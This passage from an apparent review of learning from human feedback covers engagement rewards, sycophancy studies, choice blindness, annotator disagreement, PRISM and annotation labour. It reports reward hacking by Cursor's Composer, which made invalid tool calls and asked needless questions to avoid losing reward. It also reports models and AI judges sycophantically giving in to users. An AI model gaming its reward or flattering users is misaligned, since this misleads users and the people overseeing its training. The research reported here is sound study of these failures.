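| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase means about 13 reactions per 10,000 responses instead of 10. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Too much optimisation for reactions also led the model to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in Han and colleagues' offline comparison, although they say that training maintained both. Helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

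The same reward model was much more useful for prediction. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on it, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real Love reactions. A model of users' reactions can therefore be a good measure of those reactions until training starts to exploit it.

Nie and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from Meta's social chatbots. They used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation to help select training examples, but not as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. In seven of eight releases, users engaged more with the new model than with the old one. The exception was over-optimised. On users' conversations, a reward model scored its responses higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, but a measure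 of usage fell by 2.9%. The product's goal was more use, so the results do not show whether the conversations were good for users.

How people use an answer may be a better signal than whether they click on it. The company behind the code editor Cursor uses such behaviour to train its programming model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that collects users' responses, trains the model on them, tests it and can release a new version every five hours. They argue that programmers with work to do are hard to satisfy with a trick, and that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer.

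In a test with real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These are small improvements, and Cursor does not give the number of users or the margin of error. Cursor also reports that Tab, a model that suggests code as people type, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

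Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. The training program at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

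Whether an edit stays in the code is closer to a real consequence than a thumbs up is, because the programmer has had a chance to run it. But an edit with a hidden fault can stay too, and Wen and colleagues' programming experiment suggests that a model could improve on this measure partly by writing faults that people don't notice.

### Sycophancy in current models

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which are now obsolete. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

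In October 2026, Yao, Parihar and colleagues measured the same tendency to give in to users in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families, at stages from initial training to release. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every model with further training did so at least sometimes. When the user named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The study gives no scores for the leading commercial models, which are not open.

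A single sycophancy score would be hard to interpret, because a model that holds firm when a user disputes a fact may still overpraise the user's business plan. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the research literature. They also point out that this research does not measure whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

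## How reliable a recorded preference is: the choice-blindness experiment

Methods that learn from comparisons treat a recorded choice as evidence of what a person prefers. But people sometimes defend a choice they never made. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

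Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with chatbot responses, then tested AI judges and reward models for related weaknesses.

### The swapped responses

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After half of the choices, Wu showed them the chosen response by itself on a new page and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

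Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. One person had chosen a response that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The response swapped in its place wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, but the person praised it as specific and accurate.

Language models sorted the explanations by which response they referred to, and Wu reports a manual check of the results.

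| What the explanation referred to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It said that the response on the page was not the chosen one | 18 | 9% |
| The response the person had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the third group clearly gave reasons for a choice they had not made. People in the second group did not object, but their reasons still matched their original choice.

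### What a missed swap shows

The 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is not an error rate for preference labels, because people made their choices before the swap. Failing to notice it doesn't prove that the first choice was arbitrary. Someone may choose for a good reason, then forget the details of a text they read only once and trust that the page shows their choice correctly. Wu acknowledges that annotation platforms often keep both responses visible and usually don't ask for written reasons.

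People may also notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 64 people choose between photographs or faces while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened more after swaps, even when they did not report the swap. Some people later identified swaps they had not mentioned at the time. In Wu's study, nine people objected to none of their swaps but described the manipulation in the final questionnaire.

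Wu replies that noticing a swap without reporting it makes no difference to training, because annotation platforms record only the label. This is true if a fault has reversed the labels. People discovered a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, only months after the data's release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. But when the labels are intact, a person who silently noticed the swap evidently knew what they had chosen.

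The detection rate also depends on the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of those between sad faces, counting swaps they reported afterwards.

Asking the same question again is a more direct test of whether a preference is stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot responses to each of their own questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

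There are at least two ways to explain 68% agreement. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability $q$ each time, two answers agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

which is 0.68 when $q=0.8$. People might therefore have a preference in every pair but express it only four times out of five. They might instead have a firm preference in 36% of pairs and guess in the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 is also 0.68. (Both calculations leave out ties.) Repeating each question once cannot tell these explanations apart, but several repetitions could, because the firm preferences would never change.

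### Fifteen AI judges

Wu next tested 15 language models as judges, on 200 pairs of responses each. For each pair, the judge chose a response and explained why. The next message referred matter-of-factly to the other response as the judge's choice and asked what made it stronger. Nine judges accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%.

Unlike the human participants, who had to rely on memory, the judges could reread their first answer. When Wu had the judges give a letter without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept the claim, while six still almost always rejected it. Wu concludes that some models had only been comparing the claim with their earlier wording.

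In another condition, the message correctly stated the judge's choice but said that the other response was much better and asked the judge to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% among 13 models. A programming error spoiled this condition for the other two.

These results are a reason not to discuss a verdict with an AI judge before recording it. They are less informative about ordinary AI feedback, where a program prompts the judge and records its verdict without challenging it.

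### Reward models trained on reversed labels

For the third experiment, Wu reversed a random share of the labels on 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on intact test data by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, falling by half with about 16% of the labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu warns that a standard accuracy test can miss serious damage.

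Some of this shrinkage is harmless, however. If people prefer response A to B 80% of the time, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, as in the wifi example. If a program reverses 20% of the labels at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The gap falls by almost half, to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, but the reward model still ranks A first. Choosing the best of several answers depends only on their order, and in reinforcement learning a weaker KL penalty can make up for smaller gaps.

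The damage comes from changes in how the model ranks responses. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Its accuracy hardly changed because nearly as many pairs went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then scored the chosen answers with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The model trained on those labels still gave its picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, and the original labels used to train the scoring model were also noisy.

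The damage from wrong labels depends on which pairs are mislabeled as well as how many. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu argues that real errors concentrate on close pairs, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from the AI judges, and Wu classified a judge's preference as weak solely because it contradicted the human label.

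### Answers without a settled preference

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion about. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some RLHF labels are *non-attitudes* of this kind, and that others are *constructed preferences*, which people form while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind.

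Researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. In each case, someone had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated an ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

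These 44 cases do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. The classification also depended partly on the content being scored. A changing score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude because a greeting offers little to have a preference about, but the person may have been careless.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. In 16.7% of cases where the same person rated two prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

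Inconsistent annotators also tended to rate prompts as less harmful. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

That result shows that the choice of annotators matters, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

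### When trained experts disagree

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then used written descriptions of the scores to rate each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

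The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The eight values for single raters ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall value from 0.27 to 0.53, which is only fair. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on ADHD.

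Agreement was lowest on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203, below the 0 expected by chance. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. When a colleague gave a 4, this psychiatrist gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases.

Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high scores only if the response stated that it came from an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The average of their scores, 3, matches neither standard. Clearer instructions could make them apply the same rule, but someone would first have to decide which rule is right.

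The low figures don't mean the psychiatrists would disagree as often when comparing responses. If one rater scores every response a point lower than another, this measure of agreement falls, but both still prefer the same response in each pair. Jafari and colleagues had only three raters, so their study shows that experts can disagree in this way but not how often they do.

### What more labels can cure

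Recorded preferences in these studies vary for four reasons. People make random errors, including slips and lapses of attention. Systematic bias pushes many people in the same wrong direction, such as towards longer answers. Real disagreement arises because people have different standards or values. Constructed preferences depend on how the question is asked.

The table uses invented percentages to show what happens when more people independently label the same pair. In the first two rows, A is the better answer.

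| Source of variation | One label favours A | Majority of 5 favours A | Majority of 25 favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error: each person picks A 80% of the time | 80% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| Systematic bias: B is longer, so only 40% pick A | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| Real disagreement: 60% of people prefer A | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| Constructed preference, first wording: 70% pick A | 70% | 84% | 98% |
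| Constructed preference, second wording: 30% pick A | 30% | 16% | 2% |

Collecting more labels averages out random error. If the labelers share a systematic bias, though, more labels make the majority more likely to pick the wrong answer. If people really disagree, with 60% preferring A and 40% preferring B, more labels measure that split more precisely, but someone still has to decide how to combine the two views. If people construct their preferences when asked, more labels give a more confident result for each wording of the question, but the results for different wordings contradict each other.

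Collecting more pairs, with one label each, has much the same effect, because the reward model learns whatever pattern the labels share. Developers therefore need to know which problem they have. Asking the same question again can reveal random error, and changing its wording can reveal constructed preferences. Neither method identifies a person who consistently interprets "helpful" differently from everyone else, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or statistical comparisons between groups. Finding a bias that labelers share requires an outside standard, such as a fact-check.

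### Making comparisons easier

A better interface may prevent some of these errors. Shi (2026) argues in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* that alignment researchers often treat the interface as an implementation detail, although it affects the quality of the data. Two of the six interfaces Shi compares have been tested as replacements for the usual pair of texts or clips.

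The first, *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), helps people compare long answers. It uses GPT-4 to break each answer into short claims. The interface fades claims that are less relevant to the question and links similar claims in the two answers. People can still read the full texts.

In a test, 160 people each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with a plain interface. Their choices matched the recorded ones in Anthropic's helpfulness data 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. Among the 138 people who were not always completely certain, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF.

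If the errors are random, the number of labels needed for a reliable majority is roughly proportional to $1/(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the accuracy of one label. Raising accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3% cuts that number by about half. DxHF would therefore save time unless the extra 18 seconds doubled the time per comparison.

However, "accuracy" here means agreement with earlier crowdworkers, whose labels were noisy too. The language model could also introduce its own bias through the claims it emphasises, and one participant warned that people might stop reading the answers as a whole. Shi and colleagues consider the design unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence.

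The second interface, from *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), lets people compare groups of video clips. It arranges a simulated robot's movements in a tree, with similar ones close together. A person selects two groups and says which is better, and the program turns this answer into many pairwise comparisons.

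Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this interface and ordinary pairs for 21 minutes each. Grouping produced 86.7% more preferences, and the error rate fell from 12.8% to 10.8%. The researchers measured errors against the task's true reward rather than other people's opinions. But as with InstructGPT's rankings, pairs from a single judgement are not independent, so the gain in information is smaller than 86.7%. Participants also found the interface harder to use. Robots trained on the grouped preferences scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. A widely quoted 69% improvement comes from simulated users.

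### Drawing and editing instead of ranking

Ranking also prevents people from saying what they would change. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues at Apple asked 21 professional designers to improve app and web screens written by a language model (*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, 2025). The designers spent 10.5 minutes on each of four methods: ranking two screens, writing comments, drawing on a screen and attaching comments, and editing the design directly.

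Every method produced training pairs. When the feedback was a comment or drawing, a language model revised the screen's code, and the revised screen counted as better than the original. Six researchers then judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which screen counted as better.

| Method | Annotations collected | Average time for each | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% |
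| Comments | 152 | 1 minute 27 seconds | 57.3% |
| Drawings with comments | 181 | 1 minute 13 seconds | 63.6% |
| Direct edits | 64 | 3 minutes 27 seconds | 76.1% |

Agreement on the rankings was no better than chance. Part of the difference between rankings and edits comes from the pairs being compared. The researchers had removed the worst screens beforehand, so designers often had to rank two similar ones, whereas an edited screen had been changed specifically to improve it. The agreement figures therefore show that editing produces clearer examples of what "better" means, but not that designers judge better when they edit.

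In blind comparisons, the model trained on 181 drawings did best, and the one trained on 64 edits came second. Training on comments or on more than 1,000 rankings either didn't improve the model or made it slightly worse. The six judges were members of the research team, and each pair of models was compared only about 27 times, so small differences between models are uncertain.

These methods suit work that an annotator can improve. A designer can move a button, but a patient who finds medical advice unhelpful may not be able to write something better. The usefulness of drawings and comments also depends on how well the language model carries them out. "Make this text larger" is easy to follow, while "improve the information hierarchy" requires the model to infer what the designer meant.

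### Asking again and asking how sure

Repeated questions and confidence ratings are simpler to add to an existing project. Repeating 100 out of 1,000 comparisons takes about 10% more time. If people give the same answer both times in 68% of the repeated comparisons, the standard error of that estimate is about 5 percentage points.

The repeated question should not be an exact copy of the first. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. As with AI judges, reversing the order reveals a preference for one position. The annotators also saw pairs of identical responses, which exposed anyone who wasn't reading. Their similarity ratings were highly stable, so people can be consistent when the question is clear. But similarity may be easier to judge than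 quality.

Confidence ratings are quick to collect, but filtering by them can discard useful data. After the three-day test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the pairs in which someone had called a response "much better", which left 291 of the 673 usable preferences. Its reward model predicted people's choices with 72.8% accuracy, but that figure covers only these clearer cases. Giving the "slightly better" answers less weight, instead of dropping them, would have kept some of their information.

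A project can also give more weight to consistent people. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), participants answered the same 20 scenarios twice, and those who changed fewer answers counted for more in the combined result. With 20 scenarios, the standard error of each person's consistency rate would be about 10 percentage points, too large to separate most individuals reliably. Weighting can also change the combined result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators were also stricter, so giving them more weight would have made the final verdicts stricter.

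## Whose preferences are learned: the PRISM dataset

A reward model learns the preferences of whoever labels its data, so two equally careful groups of annotators can produce different models. To study this, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, which few earlier preference datasets had done.

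### Who took part and what they did

Kirk and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour. Samples of 300 people each in the UK and the US matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers ran 33 separate national studies for the rest of the world. All the participants spoke English, and the full sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

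Participants first described themselves, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then held six conversations each: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about a topic that divides people in their community or country. Up to four language models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message in about 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the program recorded the rating as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and the participant rated two of its answers at each later turn.

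The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, because they wanted to see where people disagreed. They collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

### What differed between people

Some of the differences were in what people asked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Of the links that Kirk and colleagues tested between background and topic, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Choice of topic doesn't explain all the disagreement. When religious and irreligious people asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, their preferences still differed.

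The choice of sample also changed how the models ranked. Among US participants, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower than it did overall. Llama 7B dropped seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Rankings varied with the type of conversation too. Zephyr 7B did very well on controversial topics but not in open conversation, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Random samples of 100 people could not reliably separate the top ten models, so some of the regional differences may be noise.

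In another analysis, the researchers let a small group pick its favourite model and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. Models picked by 100 American men suited the US population less well than models picked by a representative group of 100. Models picked by 100 white Americans suited the population slightly better on average than the representative group's picks, but suited non-white Americans less well.

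No model was the first choice of a majority. When US participants saw the most popular model beside three others, they rated it highest 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In these analyses, Kirk and colleagues compared finished models and did not train a new model on each group's ratings.

### What one reward model does with disagreement

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of who reads it. Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer answer A and 40% firmly prefer answer B. Their comparisons look the same as those from one person who prefers A but picks B by mistake 40% of the time. In both cases, the best-fitting gap between the scores is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the language model starts out giving both answers equally often and the KL coefficient β is 0.1, the best policy gives B only 2% of the time, even though 40% of people prefer it.

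With more than two answers, the winner can depend on what the developer counts. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. In the invented version below, 60% of users come from richer families and 40% from poorer ones. The scores, out of 10, show how useful each group finds four possible answers.

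| Answer | Richer users | Poorer users | First choices | Average score | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: essay tips | 6 | 1 | **60%** | 4.0 | 60% |
| B: essay tips and a short note on grants | 5 | 4 | 0% | 4.6 | **67%** |
| C: application deadlines | 4 | 2 | 0% | 3.2 | 33% |
| D: detailed guide to grants | 3 | 10 | 40% | **5.8** | 40% |

A wins if the developer counts votes, and it also beats each of the other answers 60 to 40. D wins if the developer weighs strength of preference, because it helps poorer users a great deal and hurts richer users only a little. B wins if the developer scores answers by rank, because everybody puts it second.

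The last column is a form of *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. With four answers, first place is worth 3 points and last place 0. Among 100 users, B gets 200 points, A 180, D 120 and C 100, the same order as in the last column.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, provided that there is unlimited data and every pair is equally likely to come up. The reason lies in how training fits the Bradley-Terry model. If $r_a$ is the score of answer $a$ and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, the loss is lowest when, for every answer,

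$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

The left side adds up the wins the model predicts for $a$, and the right side adds up its actual wins. An answer with more actual wins therefore gets a higher score. Here the fitted scores are 0.54 for B, 0.32 for A, −0.32 for D and −0.54 for C. The model predicts that people prefer B to A 55% of the time, although 60% prefer A.

With this way of counting, the answer a language model learns to give can depend on which other answers it happens to generate for comparison. If the developer removes C, which nobody ranks above B, then A wins 60% of its comparisons and B only 50%, so A comes first. Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the richer users falsely claim to prefer C to B, B drops to 47% and A wins.

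Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. If poorer users gave D a 5 instead of a 10, they would make all the same choices, but D's average would fall from 5.8 to 3.8, below A and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages from such comparisons alone. A method can recover the order when disagreement resembles random noise that affects every answer alike. PRISM's sliders record strength, but one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60. If strength counted in full, a small group with extreme preferences could also outweigh everyone else.

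Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest at least detecting such disagreement. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without marking which were which. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. In one version of their model, judging answers by the low end of the predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

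### Three roles for an annotator

Whether ranks are the right thing to count depends on why the developer is asking people. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, like a small legislature whose decisions the developer has to respect even when it disagrees.

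| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer fits company policy best? | One verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Is this true, given what you know? | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the percentages |
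| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be allowed to say this? | By a rule that is fair, such as majority vote |

The roles also need different quality checks. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers makes sense if annotators are supposed to extend the designers' judgment, but it defeats the purpose if annotators are supposed to represent the public.

PRISM can serve as evidence about a community's views because Kirk and colleagues recruited for diversity, set no standard of their own and kept each person's ratings separate. The participants had no authority in Coyne's sense, since no developer had agreed to follow their choices. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of participation "thin" because the people who give feedback don't usually share in the profits.

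Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI screened annotators partly for agreement with its researchers. But the screening question about offensive language is better classified as evidence, because it is useful only if annotators know something the researchers don't. OpenAI instructed annotators to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't say whose standard to apply. Coyne suspects that this kind of vagueness partly explains why agreement between annotators is often low.

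Anthropic's early assistant comes closer to providing evidence of what the public thinks, because the company mostly let crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant. But the sample was narrow. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the workers all lived in the US, 68% were white and about 80% were 45 or younger. For the later Claude 3, Anthropic said only that it used several outside platforms to hire and manage crowdworkers.

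Coyne recommends different procedures for different kinds of question: extension for style, expert evidence for a medicine's dosage, community evidence for offensiveness, and authority for political controversies. The last recommendation is debatable, because a representative group could vote to withhold a plain fact. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer.

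Confusing the roles can also obscure who is responsible. A company might select annotators who agree with it, then present its model's behaviour as the choice of independent annotators.

### Ways of handling disagreement

**Representative samples** are the most direct remedy if the wrong people are giving the feedback. If mostly richer families use the admissions chatbot, people sampled from its customers will underrate information about grants. But even with a perfect sample, the developer still has to decide between the two groups. Representative samples are also expensive to recruit, and PRISM reached only English speakers who take part in paid online studies.

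Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, offers **voting rules** for making that decision. *Differential Voting* (2026) replaces the usual training loss with losses that correspond to other rules. One is Copeland's rule, which chooses the option that wins the most head-to-head contests and would pick A in the admissions example. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count, by contrast, can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

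The advantage is that the developer has to choose a rule openly instead of inheriting one from a formula, but every rule has faults. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no way of combining people's rankings of three or more options satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Choosing A respects the majority, but it gives poorer users the answer that helps them least. Elections also have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless different answers.

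Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. It does not use a single score. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) links it to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which can choose at random when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

**Personalised reward models** let the reward depend on the user as well as the answer, which avoids combining different people's preferences. The admissions chatbot could then give A to one student and D to another. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on real people in *PRISM-X*. They used the 2023 ratings to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with a personalised form of DPO. Each user had ten learned vectors, which went in front of the prompt as if they were extra words. For comparison,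 the researchers trained a second model with ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled ratings.

In 2025, 530 of the original participants returned and talked to both models, as well as to the untrained Llama and a version that received a written description of the user. They did not know which was which.

| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with the untrained Llama, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
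| Trained on the user's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Untrained Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on a diverse group's preferences, and personalisation added only about 1.5 points. The written descriptions did badly largely because they led to shorter answers. The gain from personalisation may have been small partly because each person had rated only a few dozen answers, two years earlier.

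Personalisation also risks teaching a model to flatter the person whose preferences it learns. Both trained models were more sycophantic than the others and acted more like a friend, and participants rewarded both behaviours. Participants were much more comfortable with personalisation based on ratings they had deliberately given than on traits the system had inferred about them.

Simulated users are poor substitutes for individuals in testing such models, though they would be cheaper. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the four models after reading that person's real conversations. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, whereas people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

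**Published rules set by the developer**, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, make the decision public. Coyne sees a case for leaving some decisions to the company, because it has a legitimate interest in how its product responds and clearly remains responsible for the result. The drawback is that a few employees decide for everyone, which Coyne considers elitist and paternalistic on questions that affect the public. Coyne also discusses a compromise, *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which a representative outside group writes the principles and a language model applies them.

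### Annotation as work

All these methods depend on people who do this work for pay, often in poor conditions. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and its partner organisation TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025. These workers earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, but only 30% said they were paid for that time. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

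The conditions can affect the labels too. More than half of the workers with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey also found that 87% of respondents regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The organisers recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so the survey may overrepresent those with complaints. It also covers related jobs, such as rating search results.

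WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveyed 57 data workers in Kenya. They earned around $200 a month from their main employer or platform. Most earned at least the legal minimum for similar work, but no women and only two in ten men earned enough to cover their living and working costs. Nine in ten worried about their future. The survey took place soon after more than 1,000 people lost their jobs because Meta ended a contract with a Nairobi company.

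Staff at a Dublin contractor for Meta went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition and better pay, according to SOMO, which researches multinational companies. SOMO also cites reports that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, dismissed workers who had complained about pay and conditions.

AI companies now also pay many professionals to write rubrics and model answers in their own fields. The data company Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per contractor per day, although PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have offered lawyers up to $400 an hour. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour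 on one platform to $300 on another.

Higher pay doesn't make the work secure. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (2026) describes Katya, a content marketer who lost her work to AI and joined a Mercor project. She had to install monitoring software and was one of several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Nobody told her which company would use the data or how. The project stopped two days after she started, and a manager later announced that it was over.

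In Coyne's terms, a lawyer who writes a rubric for legal advice supplies expert evidence. That suits questions with a professional standard, but using experts makes the annotators less like the public. Secrecy also makes it harder to give annotators authority, because people who don't know what a decision is for can hardly make it on the public's behalf.
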